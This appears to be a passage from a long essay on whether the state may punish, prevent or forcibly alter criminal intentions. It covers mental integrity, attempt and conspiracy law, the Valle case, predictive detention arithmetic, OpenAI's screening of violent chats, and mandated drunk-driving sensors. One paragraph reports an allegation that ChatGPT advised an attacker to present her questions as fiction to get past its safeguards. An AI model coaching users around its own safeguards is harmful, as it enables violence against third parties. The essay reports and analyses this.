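Brennan-Marquez also thinks Mendlow has the link backwards. In an abstract reproduced in CrimProf Blog's *Brennan-Marquez on The Power to Punish* (2019), he argues that the power to control an activity entails the power to punish it, since the state may not forcibly stop something it has no authority to penalise afterwards. This is false as a claim about all uses of force, because an officer may drag a sleepwalker out of traffic even though no court could punish the sleepwalker for being there. The claim is more plausible if it covers only stopping things because they are criminal, but then it is compatible with Mendlow's principle.

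Brennan-Marquez also worries that the Enforceability Constraint would expand state power. Governments may legitimately punish a great many activities, and if Mendlow is right, they may in principle control all of them directly. Brennan-Marquez considers this "a vast and startling development". Mendlow replies that his principle neither licenses nor encourages unjustified police violence.

That reply is fair for an ordinary police force, which must still use reasonable force and follow proper procedures. It is less reassuring for a governing system with gentler and more precise tools. Police now hold back partly because stopping a crime sometimes means cutting down the tree. If a system could stop every offence painlessly, the Enforceability Constraint would give it no reason to hold back, and any objection would need a different basis.

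### A device that removes intentions

At present, stopping a thought by force would meet obstacles like those in the treehouse case. Officials might misread the person's mind, and the available drugs and procedures might damage his health or personality. These obstacles are practical, so they can't show that the intrusion is wrong in principle. Mendlow therefore imagines a device that detects malevolent intentions very reliably and removes them without other damage. If the state could legitimately use it on people merely because their intentions were wrong, his argument against punishing thought would fail.

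Suppose the device finds a man's decision to kill his neighbour and deletes it while he sleeps. He wakes up with his memories, tastes and health intact, and his neighbour is safer. In Mendlow's view, the state has still wronged the man by manipulating his mind by force, whether or not it caused him pain, injured him or made a mistake. Other philosophers have imagined treating a whole population in a similar way, with a computer called the God Machine.

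But the police override people's control of their bodies all the time to enforce the law, and Mendlow only begins to explain why minds are different. Drawing on Seana Shiffrin, he suggests that people's thoughts determine who they are far more than their actions do. People have an interest in controlling who they are, and therefore in controlling what is in their minds, and Mendlow assumes that this interest outweighs the state's interest in enforcing the law. He adds that the state has to justify overriding a right, rather than the person who holds it having to justify keeping it.

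This argument better explains why the state shouldn't rewrite a man's deepest convictions than why it shouldn't remove a single intention. Someone who decides on Tuesday to kill his neighbour and has dropped the idea by Friday is much the same person as before. A defender of the right could answer that officials shouldn't decide which of a man's thoughts are important to his identity. Wallace-Wolf's argument about the interest in thinking may also help, because deleting a man's conclusion interferes with his thinking, however little it changes him.

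The right can't protect people from every influence on their minds, because even a police officer who talks to a man gives him perceptions and beliefs he may not want. Mendlow tentatively suggests that such perceptions may fall outside the right, and that compulsory schooling may be acceptable because a liberal education engages a child's reason, whereas brainwashing bypasses it. These answers leave a gap that a powerful governing system could use. With enough information about a man, it could choose which news stories he read and which old friends he happened to meet, until he lost interest in murder. This would bypass his judgement, but he would experience only ordinary sights and conversations, so it is unclear whether it would count as "direct and forcible" manipulation.

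Mendlow's precept that punishment should target only the criminal action lets the state punish murder without punishing the intention that murder requires. Under this precept, no part of a poisoner's sentence is for what he had in mind. This answers another possible objection, that if the state may not punish intentions, it might not be allowed to punish murder either.

### When public safety overrides the right

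In *Washington v. Harper* (1990), a mentally ill prisoner argued that the state should not force antipsychotic drugs on him unless it could prove that he would have consented if competent. The Supreme Court rejected this argument and held that a state may medicate a seriously mentally ill prisoner against his will if it establishes that he is dangerous to himself or others and that the treatment is in his medical interest.

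Mendlow thinks the decision shows that a right of mental integrity exists but can give way, though it might seem to show that there is no such right. He compares the case to that of a man who ties his boat to someone else's dock during a storm, against the owner's wishes. The man acts permissibly, but he must pay for any damage to the dock, which would be puzzling if the emergency had cancelled the owner's rights. Similarly, the prisoner's right explains why the treatment must be no more intrusive than necessary and must end as soon as possible.

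The answer depends on the state's reason for interfering. The police may cause a gunman excruciating pain to make him drop a gun he is pointing at a child, but a court may not inflict the same pain as punishment. Mendlow applies this distinction to the mind. Suppose that a terrorist is about to detonate a bomb and the police are too far away to handcuff him. They can shoot him or throw a stun grenade that will briefly disrupt his intention. Mendlow presumes that they may throw the grenade, even though it does the terrorist no medical good. They would throw it to prevent the explosion, not because his intention deserves censure.

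The terrorist already has a bomb, so the example doesn't show that the state may interfere with someone who has only had a thought. But Mendlow also sees no barrier in principle to preventively detaining people on the basis of their thoughts alone. The state would have to prove that the thought was exceptionally dangerous and that nothing less intrusive than detention could remove the danger. He doubts that any state could ever prove this, and he says that no jurisdiction takes the possibility seriously. Several American states detain "sexually violent predators" after their prison terms end, but even they require proof of past violent conduct.

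Mendlow's doubt is about what a state could prove, and a more powerful state could prove more. The protection against being *stopped* for a thought therefore depends on how much the state can prove, while the protection against being *punished* for one is not meant to.

Greater power would weaken it in one way and strengthen it in another. Better mind-reading would make it easier to show that an intention was dangerous, but better control over actions would make it harder to show that detention was necessary. If a governing system can reliably knock the cup from a poisoner's hand, it doesn't need to lock up everyone who is thinking about poison. People with dangerous thoughts would be most at risk of detention under a government that could read minds but couldn't reliably block acts. If such a government detected a virologist's firm decision to release a deadly pathogen, and she could make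 the pathogen at home in a few days without anyone noticing, the government might satisfy both of Mendlow's conditions.

The government might also claim that using the device was kinder than imprisonment. Mendlow considers the stun grenade preferable to a bullet partly because briefly disrupting the mind is a mild intrusion, and a government could say something similar about deleting one intention and letting the virologist go home. But the device's effect, unlike the grenade's, may be permanent. His account doesn't settle the difficult question of whether permanently losing an intention is worse than losing several years of freedom.

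Even if the government proved necessity, the virologist would keep some protection. It could not censure her for the intention, and it would have to choose the mildest effective measure and release her when the danger had passed. The comparison with the dock suggests that it might also owe her compensation. These protections distinguish prevention from punishment, but she might find it hard to see the difference while locked up, and they would protect her little if the government alone decided whether she was still dangerous.

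American courts accept reasons other than public safety for altering a mind. In *Sell v. United States* (2003), the Supreme Court allowed the government to medicate a defendant against his will to make him fit to stand trial on serious charges, even if he endangers nobody. The treatment must be medically appropriate, unlikely to have side effects that make the trial unfair, and necessary for important interests connected with the trial, taking account of less intrusive alternatives. This raises a question for Mendlow. If the need for a trial can override the right of mental integrity, might the need to stop a seriously wrong thought override it too?

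The legal scholar Stephen Morse defends the medication by arguing that treating psychosis increases a person's freedom of thought. That would distinguish the psychotic defendant from a man who has decided with a clear head to kill. Mendlow isn't sure the courts are right to allow the medication. He thinks that either the need for a trial is more pressing than the need to stop wrongful thoughts, or forcing drugs on defendants before trial is wrong as well. He rejects the remaining possibility, that both needs justify the intrusion, but allows that some people may find his rejection hasty.

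He also concedes that philosophers know too little about the state's power to enforce the law, or about the right of mental integrity, to be confident that wrongness alone could never justify an intrusion. This concession is large because his argument is supposed to support a categorical ban on punishing thought, so its premise about disrupting thoughts must be categorical too. He actually defends something closer to a strong presumption against intrusion, with the burden of proof on the state.

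### Altering the minds of offenders

A person who has committed a crime is in a weaker position to object to government intervention than someone who has only thought about one. European and American jurisdictions have long given sex offenders drugs that lower testosterone. In *Punishing Intentions and Neurointerventions*, Birks and Buyx discuss making neurointerventions of this general kind mandatory. These treatments act physically, chemically or biologically on the brain to make some kinds of offending less likely. Advances in neuroscience might extend them to a broader range of offenders, and they could be cheaper, more effective and more humane than existing punishments.

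The Enforceability Constraint doesn't rule this out. The offender has done something the police could have stopped by force, so the state may punish him. The question is whether the punishment may include altering his mind.

The philosopher Thomas Douglas compares compulsory treatment with imprisonment. Most people accept that the state may imprison a serious offender without his consent, although he would otherwise have a right to move freely. If he loses some of that right by committing a crime, he may also lose some of his right against medical interference. The usual reply is that people's rights over their bodies are stronger than their right to free movement. Douglas doubts that this is always true, and a short course of injections does seem a smaller imposition than ten years in prison.

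Elizabeth Shaw, a legal scholar, objects to interventions that instil particular values in an offender, because they change his relationship with the state. He can answer back when officials argue with him, and may occasionally be right, but he can no longer disagree if they can install their own values in his brain. Shaw is more willing to accept treatment that strengthens a general capacity such as self-control, which is close to Morse's point about psychosis. Drugs that suppress sexual desire don't fit neatly into either category, because they don't teach the offender anything and may not improve his judgement.

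Birks and Buyx argue that people who accept prison can still have a special reason to object to neurointerventions, even though prison also changes people's minds, often for the worse. When the state imposes a neurointervention, it intends to interfere with the offender's mental states, whereas the mental harm of prison can be an unintended side effect, and they think intentional harm is worse. Their argument is strongest when prison is meant only to confine the offender. A judge who imprisons a man so that fear of going back will change his plans also intends to affect his mind. But she does so by giving him a reason to stop offending that he can weigh for himself, which a drug does not do.

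Mendlow's comparison with the gunman suggests a compromise. The state could not impose a neurointervention as a punishment, just as it could not sentence the gunman to excruciating pain, but it might impose one to protect the public under conditions like those in *Harper*. The length of the treatment would then depend on how long the offender remained dangerous, not on how serious his crime had been. A murderer who no longer threatened anybody would get no treatment, while a less serious offender might have to take the drugs for years.

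### Legal protection for minds

The United States Constitution doesn't mention mental integrity, so American courts have protected it through other rights. In *Rennie v. Klein* (1978), a federal court in New Jersey held that the right of privacy is broad enough to protect "one's mental processes from governmental interference". In *Riggins v. Nevada* (1992), the Supreme Court found that a state had violated due process by medicating a defendant during his trial. The trial court had not found that the drugs were medically appropriate and necessary for anyone's safety, or that no less intrusive alternative was available.

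These cases are about altering minds, and the law on reading minds is less settled. Many American scholars have assumed that the constitutional privilege against self-incrimination forbids mind-reading devices. In *A Modest Defense of Mind Reading*, Brennan-Marquez argues instead that the privilege covers only evidence that involves a "communicative act" by the suspect. A device that took information from a suspect's brain without getting him to communicate might therefore be lawful.

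The legal scholar Marc Jonathan Blitz describes a simple response to such technologies. The constitution would forbid the state to monitor or interfere with anyone's thoughts under any circumstances, restoring by law the absolute protection that thought once had naturally. That would protect the virologist completely. But it would also seem to prevent a prison from treating a dangerous psychotic inmate against his will, and perhaps stop the police from throwing the stun grenade. Anyone who accepts those uses of force must allow exceptions to the right and specify them.

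Legislators have started with narrower rules. Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity and information from it. In 2024, Colorado and California extended their consumer privacy laws to neural data, but those laws regulate businesses and would not stop a police force from using Mendlow's device. In November 2025, UNESCO's member states adopted a recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology that covers both governments and companies but is not binding.

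The bioethicists Jennifer Blumenthal-Barby and Peter Ubel doubt that people need a separate right of mental integrity. They object that more familiar rights already provide the protection it would offer, and that it would demand too much, since people generally have no duty not to influence or interpret one another's minds. *In defence of mental integrity*, by the philosopher Sean Aas, responds to both objections. The objection that the right demands too much is a good reason to limit it to direct and forcible intrusions, as Mendlow does. The objection that it is unnecessary is harder to accept in a case like Mendlow's example of involuntary hypnosis by light and sound, which the police could use to make a man abandon his plan without touching him, searching his house or locking him up. If they have still wronged him, it is difficult to explain why without appealing to a right over his own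 mind.

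## When a fantasy becomes a plan

A right of mental integrity protects a person's mind, but it doesn't stop an officer from taking the poison out of a would-be poisoner's hand. Once someone has begun to carry out an intention, the state may stop them by force and can often punish them as well. Much therefore depends on when they begin, and lawmakers have defined that moment in several different ways.

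PBS Wisconsin's recorded lecture *Thought Crimes* gives an example that shows why they disagree. A woman raises her arm to hail a cab to the shop, where she will buy cereal to build up her strength for robbing a bank tomorrow. She sees every step as part of the robbery, but a police officer standing beside her would notice nothing odd, because she could be stretching or waving to a friend.

### Preparing and attempting

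American courts traditionally punished attempts but not mere preparation, and they counted conduct as an attempt only when it came close to the completed crime. In 1927 New York's highest court overturned the attempted-robbery conviction of Charles Rizzo, who had driven around the city with three other men, two of them armed, looking for a man with a payroll. The court reasoned that because the men never found him, they had not come dangerously near to robbing him.

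The Model Penal Code set an earlier threshold for attempt. It requires a "substantial step" in a course of conduct planned to end in the crime, and the step must strongly corroborate the person's criminal purpose. Its examples include lying in wait, scouting the intended location and searching for the intended victim, so Rizzo would probably have lost under it. The code also excuses a person who voluntarily and completely gives up the crime, which preserves some of the chance to repent that Duff values.

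Under this test, liability depends on both how firmly the person has decided to act and what else he could have been doing. Many people keep rat poison at home, so buying it can be innocent. If the buyer mixes it into a bottle of whisky and takes the bottle to his neighbour, there is no innocent explanation. But a man who plans to use his own kitchen knife may do nothing suspicious until he reaches the victim's door, even if he decided long before.

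English law still imposes liability fairly late for most crimes, because an act must be "more than merely preparatory" to count as an attempt. In *R v Geddes* (1996), the Court of Appeal quashed the conviction of a man who had entered a school's toilets without permission and whose rucksack held a large knife, rope and masking tape. The judges had little doubt about his intent, but he had not yet approached a pupil.

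For terrorism, Parliament set the point of criminal liability much earlier. Under the Terrorism Act 2006, a person who intends to commit an act of terrorism is guilty if he engages in "any conduct in preparation for giving effect to his intention", and the maximum sentence is life imprisonment. He need not have chosen a target. If Geddes had intended terrorism, packing the rucksack would have been enough. McNeil Willson (2014), in *Beware the terrorist lurking in your bookcase*, complained that Britain's counter-terrorism laws were beginning to criminalise what people say and think. That overstates the reach of this offence, which does require conduct, though almost any conduct is enough.

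### The case of Gilberto Valle

Conspiracy law can also apply earlier than attempt law. Two people who genuinely agree to commit a crime may already be guilty of conspiracy, although many American statutes also require one of them to do something to advance the plan, such as buying rope. One reason to intervene so early is that an agreement is harder to drop than a private decision, because someone else now expects you to turn up. But people can use the same words to plan a crime and to make up a story together.

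Gilberto Valle was a New York City police officer with a wife, a baby daughter and no criminal record. According to the Second Circuit federal appeals court in *United States v. Gilberto Valle* (2015), he also belonged to a website called Dark Fetish Network. There he sent strangers photographs of women he knew, including his wife, and discussed kidnapping, torturing, cooking and eating the women. His wife found disturbing pictures on their shared laptop and installed spyware, which led her to the chats. She moved out with their daughter and contacted the federal authorities.

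Prosecutors charged Valle with conspiring to kidnap five women. They named three of the 24 people he had corresponded with as his partners: a man in New Jersey, someone apparently in Pakistan, and a man in England who called himself Moody Blues. The chats contained dates and prices. Valle had searched the internet for how to make chloroform and kidnap people. He had also been on one woman's street two days after supposedly agreeing to kidnap her, and he gave an agent a false reason for being there.

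The most worrying evidence concerned Kimberly Sauer, a college friend of Valle's who lived in Maryland. In July 2012 Valle sent Moody Blues a document called "Abducting and Cooking Kimberly: A Blueprint", with a target date in September. On 20 July he searched for "how to chloroform a girl". Two days later he had lunch with Sauer, and that evening he wrote to Moody Blues that she had looked "absolutely mouthwatering".

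The jury convicted him after a 13-day trial. Jurors don't give reasons, but after reading the blueprint they could easily have taken the lunch for reconnaissance. The trial judge, Paul Gardephe, suspected that disgust had also played a part. Prosecutors had repeatedly reminded the jury that Valle was a police officer, and Gardephe worried that the jurors had held him to a higher standard for that reason.

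In *United States v. Valle*, Gardephe had to decide whether a rational jury could find that criminal intent had "crystallized" into a genuine agreement. He concluded it could not and acquitted Valle of conspiracy. The appeals court agreed in December 2015, with one of the three judges dissenting.

Both courts relied heavily on how the prosecution had sorted the evidence. An FBI agent testified that investigators had classed Valle's conversations with 21 of his 24 correspondents as fantasy and the other three as real, because the real ones had names, dates and practical details. But the fantasy chats had those too, and both groups included photographs of real women, fees for kidnapping them, claims of surveillance, and ovens big enough for a person. One July evening, Valle discussed kidnapping a woman in a "real" chat, then discussed kidnapping the same woman in a "fantasy" chat an hour later.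 Such details couldn't prove intent in the three "real" cases, because they hadn't proved it in the other 21.

The plots were also hard to take seriously. Valle had supposedly agreed to kidnap one woman in Manhattan and another in Ohio on the same day in February 2012, while luring his wife to India or Pakistan to be killed. He owned no human-sized oven and no mountain house. When a date passed, he and his correspondents moved on to another woman. The blueprint included Sauer's photograph and gave her correct age and marital status, but a false surname, date of birth and birthplace. When Moody Blues asked for her address, Valle claimed not to be sure of it. He had seen Sauer on earlier trips to Maryland, and his wife and daughter came to the lunch.

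In a brief hosted by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2015), clinicians Frederick Berlin and Chris Kraft argued that people commonly include friends and acquaintances in their fantasies. They also said that the internet makes taboo fantasies more visible but not a stronger sign of crime.

The courts ruled for Valle under the rule that if the evidence supports guilt and innocence about equally, a reasonable jury must have a reasonable doubt. They did not find that he was harmless. The dissenting judge thought the evidence about Sauer was enough, and his view isn't absurd, because a person can have fantasies about one woman and plans for another. Valle had also used a restricted police database to look up a woman he had discussed kidnapping. The jury convicted him separately for that search, and the appeals court reversed the conviction because the computer-crime statute was ambiguous,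 not because the search was innocent.

A related case had evidence that Valle's lacked. Another man accused of plotting a kidnapping with Valle's New Jersey correspondent also claimed to have been fantasising. But he had discussed the plan by telephone, crossed state lines to meet his correspondent, and looked at places to leave a body. The appeals court held that a reasonable jury could find a real conspiracy. People who are only telling each other a story have little reason to drive to another state and look for somewhere to leave a body.

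Valle spent 20 months in custody before he was sentenced. A device that could distinguish a wish from a decision might have freed him much sooner, if he was telling the truth about only fantasizing. If he was lying, it would have removed the main obstacle to convicting him. But reading his mind alone would not have proved an agreement, because on the Second Circuit's approach at least two people must actually intend to commit the crime.

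### The dud bomb

Police sometimes get the evidence that Valle's prosecutors lacked by giving a suspect the chance to act. Suppose an undercover officer sells a man a van full of fake explosives. The man parks it beside a crowded market, walks to a safe distance and dials the number he thinks will set it off. Although the fake explosives could not have hurt anyone, in most of the United States he is still guilty of attempted murder.

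The law was once less clear. Hasnas (2002) explains in *Once More unto the Breach* that courts used to excuse "legal" impossibility but not "factual" impossibility. An attempt was legally impossible if the acts the person intended would not have been a crime even if completed. It was factually impossible if a circumstance the person didn't know about or couldn't control prevented the crime.

But many cases fitted both descriptions. In one of Hasnas's examples, Clarissa means to put arsenic in her unfaithful husband's coffee but puts in sugar. All she did was sweeten his coffee, which is legal, so her attempt was legally impossible. But she failed only because she mistook sugar for arsenic, so it was also factually impossible. Judges complained of a "morass of confusion", and by 2002 thirty-seven states had explicitly abolished the defence. Most state legislatures that changed the rule followed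 the Model Penal Code, under which liability depends on the facts as the defendant believed them to be.

A person is still not guilty of an attempt if the law they believe they are breaking doesn't exist. If Laura goes hunting on a legal day, believing the season is over because she has its closing date wrong, she is not guilty, because the law doesn't forbid what she intends to do. If her friend Frank hunts that same day, knowing the closing date but mistakenly thinking it has passed, he is guilty of attempting to hunt out of season.

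The case for punishing the man with the dud bomb is strong. Someone who buys a working bomb and makes the same telephone call has made the same choice for the same reason, and the only difference is who sold them the bomb. It would be strange if that made one of them a murderer and left the other innocent. The man with the dud has also shown that he will go through with it, which no one could show about Valle.

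A sting can help create the intention it is meant to detect, though. The officer supplies the bomb and perhaps some of the resolve to use it. In *Jacobson v. United States* (1992), the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a man who had ordered illegal photographs of minors after government agents had spent 26 months sending him letters and questionnaires. The Court found that prosecutors had not proved he was disposed to commit the crime before the government approached him. A system that could arrange people's circumstances in detail would need this limit even more than the police do, because it could find almost anyone's breaking point and treat their giving in as proof that they already intended the crime.

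Hasnas rejects the modern rule. He thinks it confuses moral with criminal responsibility, and he wants to restore and extend the old defence. His best example is Jean-Claude, who drives a needle through a doll in the sincere belief that this will kill his enemy. The Model Penal Code allows a judge to reduce or dismiss such a charge if neither the conduct nor the person is a public danger. That is a sensible way to deal with Jean-Claude, but it implies that a murderous intention and a bodily movement do not always justify the full charge.

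These cases would become the norm under a government that could block every act, because no bomb would work. People who accept punishing the man at the market can't object to punishing attempts under such a government merely because nobody was in danger.

### Whether these laws punish thoughts

Prosecutors would say that they are punishing the man at the market for an attempt. But dialling a telephone hurts no one, so it can seem that he goes to prison for what he was thinking. Mendlow argues that if courts took seriously his precept about targeting only the criminal action, they would have to change how they punish attempts and terrorism as well as hate crimes.

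An intention can legitimately affect how serious an action is, such as tipping powder into a neighbour's tea. The 2012 Verdict legal column *How the Government May, and May Not, Punish People's Thoughts and Words* applies the same idea to hatred. A racist who kills for money has not committed a hate crime, because racism wasn't his motive.

This defence works well for the man at the market. Trying to blow up a crowd is a different action from ringing home, even if his fingers move in the same way. It works less well for someone who buys a bus ticket to look for a target and then faces a possible life sentence under the Terrorism Act. Buying the ticket is an act, but such a small one that it is hard to believe the sentence is for that. The complaint that the law is really punishing a thought gets stronger as the step gets smaller and the penalty gets larger. One remedy would be to keep the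 offences that cover early steps, so that the police can intervene, but to limit the sentence to fit what the person has done.

### Restraint before any crime

A government could also restrain a dangerous person without convicting him of anything. Officials already restrain people with contagious diseases and some people with severe mental illness this way. Most lawyers are more reluctant to allow it for a sane adult, because he can choose to obey the law and the courts can punish him if he doesn't.

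Kimberly Ferzan thinks this leaves a gap. She argues that a responsible person who begins to threaten others makes himself liable to restraint, and she models the argument on self-defence. If a man comes at you with a knife, you don't have to wait for him to stab you, or for a court to convict him. By attacking you, he has lost part of his right not to be pushed to the ground. Pushing him is defence rather than punishment, so it must stop when the danger does, and you may not break his arm if closing a door would be enough.

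This argument fits the buyer well, because he has chosen to start on a murder. It doesn't fit the daydreamer, and it shouldn't fit the intender either if Ferzan and Alexander are right that nobody is culpable for an intention alone. Someone who disagrees, as Mendlow does, might extend Ferzan's argument to the intender, but would then have to explain how he had begun to threaten anyone.

The usual objection to locking people up on a prediction is that it treats them as objects. An official who detains a man because he will probably kill seems to regard him the way a meteorologist regards a storm, as something to forecast rather than as a person who could still decide not to kill.

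That objection is serious when the prediction rests on a man's age, his address or a scan of his brain. It has less force against Ferzan, because on her account the man's own choice gives the state its reason to act. It still applies in part, because officials would need a forecast to decide how long to hold him, and he might stay in custody for years because of one bottle of poison. The disrespect lies in using a forecast to take away a right that the person has done nothing to lose, not in forecasting itself, since people lock their doors at night without insulting anyone.

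### The arithmetic of prediction

Even if accurate predictions could justify detention, most of the people an accurate detector flags may be harmless, because killers are rare. Suppose that 500 people in a country of 50 million will kill someone this year, and that a detector is right about 99 per cent of those who will kill and 99 per cent of those who won't. It flags 495 of the 500 killers, but it also flags 1 per cent of everyone else, or about 500,000 people. Only about one flagged person in a thousand is a future killer.

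Killers are so rare in this population that the detector flags far more harmless people than killers, even with a low false-alarm rate (the share of harmless people it flags). Lowering that rate would matter much more than improving the detector's ability to catch killers, since it already misses only five.

| False-alarm rate | Future killers flagged | Harmless people flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
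|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 495 | about 500,000 | 0.1% |
| 0.01% | 495 | about 5,000 | 9% |
| 0.001% | 495 | about 500 | 50% |
| 0.0001% | 495 | about 50 | 91% |

Suppose the government has the second detector, which wrongly flags one harmless person in ten thousand. About 9 per cent of the people on its list are future killers, which is a good reason to talk to everyone on it. A few hundred officers could make the 5,500 visits, though ten out of eleven would bother somebody harmless. The same odds might also justify watching some of these people for a short time, if a court approved and the watching stopped when it turned up nothing. With the first detector, even the visits look hard to defend, because police would call on half a million harmless households.

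Detention is different, although someone who simply added up the years might approve of it. If each victim would otherwise have lived another 40 years, 495 murders destroy almost 20,000 years of life, while holding everyone on the second detector's list for a year would take about 5,000 years of liberty from the harmless people among them. The objection has to be that the government would knowingly imprison 5,000 people who were going to hurt nobody and, in many cases, had done nothing to make themselves liable. On Ferzan's account, it could restrain only those who had begun to threaten someone, and the flag by itself doesn't identify them.

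A second test would help if it made different mistakes from the detector. In that case, officers who interviewed everyone on the list and were also right 99 per cent of the time would pick out about 490 killers and 50 harmless people, so about nine in ten of their suspicions would be correct. But a harmless man whose fantasies the detector flags as plans may well look guilty to the officer who reads them next. In Valle's case, eight to ten agents and at least two lawyers helped to sort the chats, and the same details seem to have misled them all.

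A detector of intentions, rather than one that somehow forecasts killings, would also make other errors. Some people who firmly intend to kill will change their minds, and some who will kill this year, for example in a drunken fight, have no intention of doing so today.

### Fantasies typed to a chatbot

OpenAI already conducts large-scale screening of what people write to its chatbot, ChatGPT, for signs of violence. *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes the procedure. Automated systems flag conversations, and trained staff read them in context. If the staff find an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others", the company notifies the police, even if the user has not mentioned a target, a method or a time.

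OpenAI loosened its criteria for referring users to police after it declined to report someone who later killed people. In June 2025, its systems flagged a user in Canada who had described gun violence. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, about a dozen employees discussed the account, and some wanted to call the police. Managers decided against it, and the company banned the account. In February 2026, the user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, told the Canadian government that staff had seen no "credible and imminent planning" at the time, but that the company would refer the account to police under its revised rules.

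OpenAI's referrals to law enforcement have since increased sharply. Mint's *OpenAI ignored employee pleas to report a violent ChatGPT user*, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, puts the earlier figure at roughly 15 to 30 a year. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company made more than 200 between July and September 2026. OpenAI says these referrals are disrupting violent plots, but it has not disclosed how many led to arrests or charges, or how many conversations it screened to find them, so nobody outside the company can work out its false-alarm rate.

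Rijo describes one case that the company cites as support. A Brazilian farmer had allegedly spent two months discussing with ChatGPT plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which told the Brazilian authorities, and they held him for 54 days before releasing him with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from the boy. His lawyer says that he is not guilty and that investigators received only his messages, not ChatGPT's replies. If so, they lacked important evidence, because half of a conversation may not show whether it was planning or role-play.

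A fictional setting doesn't settle the question either. CityNews' *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports* (2026) reports a magazine's allegation that ChatGPT advised the Tumbler Ridge attacker to present her questions as fiction to get around its safeguards. Her chats may therefore have looked like fiction, unlike Valle's, which looked like plans but may have been fiction.

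Mint also describes a teenager in Texas who had ChatGPT role-play a shooting at his school for hours at a time. He uploaded pictures of himself with a gun and a map of the building. OpenAI's leaders decided not to report him, partly out of a general concern for users' privacy, and employees know of no violence by him since. The leaders may have been right about him, or lucky so far. But if the police had locked him up and no shooting had followed, many people would have counted that as a success. Mistaken detentions are hard to recognise because the detained person can't show that he would have done nothing, whereas an attack that officials failed to prevent is soon in the news. Officials who learn only from the mistakes they can see will therefore tend to flag more and more people. Talking to someone or watching him for a short time at least leaves him free to show that they were wrong.

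## Making wrongdoing impossible

To detain people before they commit a crime, officials have to guess who is dangerous, and many guesses will be wrong. A government could avoid guessing by making the crime impossible for everyone. *Should We Make Crime Impossible?*, by the law professor Michael Rich, calls such a measure an impossibility structure and gives it three defining features.

To count as an impossibility structure, a measure must first be required by the government. A law requiring bars on every window would qualify, but a woman's decision to put bars on her own windows would not. Second, the measure must aim to make the crime practically impossible. A device that applied a car's brakes at a red light would stop drivers whatever they had decided, while a traffic camera only gives them a reason to stop. Third, it must apply to everyone. American courts often order convicted drunk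 drivers to fit an ignition interlock, which keeps the car from starting until the driver gives a clean breath sample. Rich counts that as traditional crime control because a court has first found that the driver broke the law. A rule putting an interlock in every new car would be an impossibility structure, and the government would have to justify restricting millions of people who had done nothing wrong.

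### The car that won't start

In 2008 the American government and the car industry began developing a sensor to replace the interlock's breath tube. It would measure the driver's alcohol level from the air he breathes out or by shining infrared light on his skin, and the car would not move if he was over the legal limit. A sober driver would hardly notice it. Rich examines what would happen if every new car had to have one.

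Accidents involving drunk drivers killed more than 10,000 people in the United States in 2009, almost a third of all road deaths. Police made more than 1.4 million arrests for drunk driving the next year, and an arrest could cost even a first offender over $10,000. A sensor that kept a car from starting when the driver was drunk would protect other road users and save the driver from a conviction and perhaps prison. Sober drivers would also benefit if these sensors replaced checkpoints, where police typically arrest about one in every hundred drivers they stop and delay the other 99 for nothing. Police also choose where to set up checkpoints, which critics say lets them concentrate on poor and minority neighbourhoods, whereas sensors would apply the same test everywhere.

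The sensor takes away a choice, but American law recognises no right to commit a crime, so a drunk man whose car won't start has no legal complaint. However, the sensor may also stop someone who is under the limit. If the limit is 0.08, a small measurement error could strand a driver at 0.079. Rich thinks society can give this driver's interest less weight, because alcohol impairs driving even below the limit. Someone who has drunk nothing has a stronger complaint if a broken sensor keeps them from getting to work or to the doctor.

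Rich would set the threshold slightly below the legal limit, so that fewer drunk drivers could start the car, though some drivers just under the limit couldn't start it either. He notes that this reverses Blackstone's maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. The reversal is defensible here because needing a taxi is a much smaller harm than being wrongly convicted and possibly imprisoned.

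Nobody could hold a hearing before the car refused to start, because the driver would be sober by the time it ended. Rich suggests letting drivers seek a remedy afterwards. But the car would have to keep a record for that, and insurers and advertisers would want to see it because it would show when the owner drinks.

Emergencies are harder. Rich imagines a man who is over the limit when his wife goes into labour, and nobody else can drive her. An override button would help him, but other drunk people would press it too, and they are poor judges of what counts as an emergency. Rich doesn't decide whether to allow an override, but adds that without one, people who might have to drive would drink less. That makes sense for an expectant father, who knows he might have to drive, but it wouldn't help someone who unexpectedly has to flee a wildfire.

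The sensor would also weaken the law's role in teaching people right from wrong. When a court punishes a drunk driver, it tells him and everyone else that what he did was wrong. The better the sensor works, the fewer such lessons there are. People may come to regard drunk driving as something that is not done, but Rich distinguishes this pressure to conform from a moral lesson. A woman who has only ever owned cars with sensors may not know why she shouldn't drive drunk when she borrows a car without one. Still, Rich thinks the loss would be modest, because courts would go on punishing reckless driving and driving on other drugs.

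The sensor would also make an attempt weaker evidence of intent. Without it, a man unsure whether he was over the limit would stay out of the driver's seat in case he broke the law. If he knows the car will stop him, he can press the starter to find out, and an observer couldn't tell him apart from a man who means to drive drunk. The same problem would arise for graver crimes under a government that could block every act. Dialling a bomb's number is strong evidence of murderous intent only if the person dialling thinks the bomb might go off.

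Drunk drivers have proved good at defeating interlocks, and Rich expects the most determined to get around the sensor too. If the police moved officers to other crimes because drunk driving seemed to be over, the most dangerous offenders would be the least likely to get caught. Drunk driving would therefore have to remain a crime.

### The stalled mandate

In section 24220 of the 2021 infrastructure act, Congress directed the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) to require drunk-driving prevention technology in all new passenger vehicles, according to Mondaq's *The Government Mandated “Kill Switch” Coming To A Vehicle Near You* (2026). Manufacturers may fit a device that detects blood alcohol of 0.08 per cent or more, a system that monitors the driver for signs of impairment, or both.

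Lawmakers expected the requirement to take effect as early as 2026. The Independent's *Federal law would stop the cars of drunk or impaired drivers* reports that the House of Representatives voted 268 to 164 in January 2026 against removing its funding. But according to The Blaze's *Kill-Switch Update* (2026), NHTSA told Congress in February that existing detectors had an "unacceptably high" error rate near the legal limit, and it still had not proposed a rule by late October.

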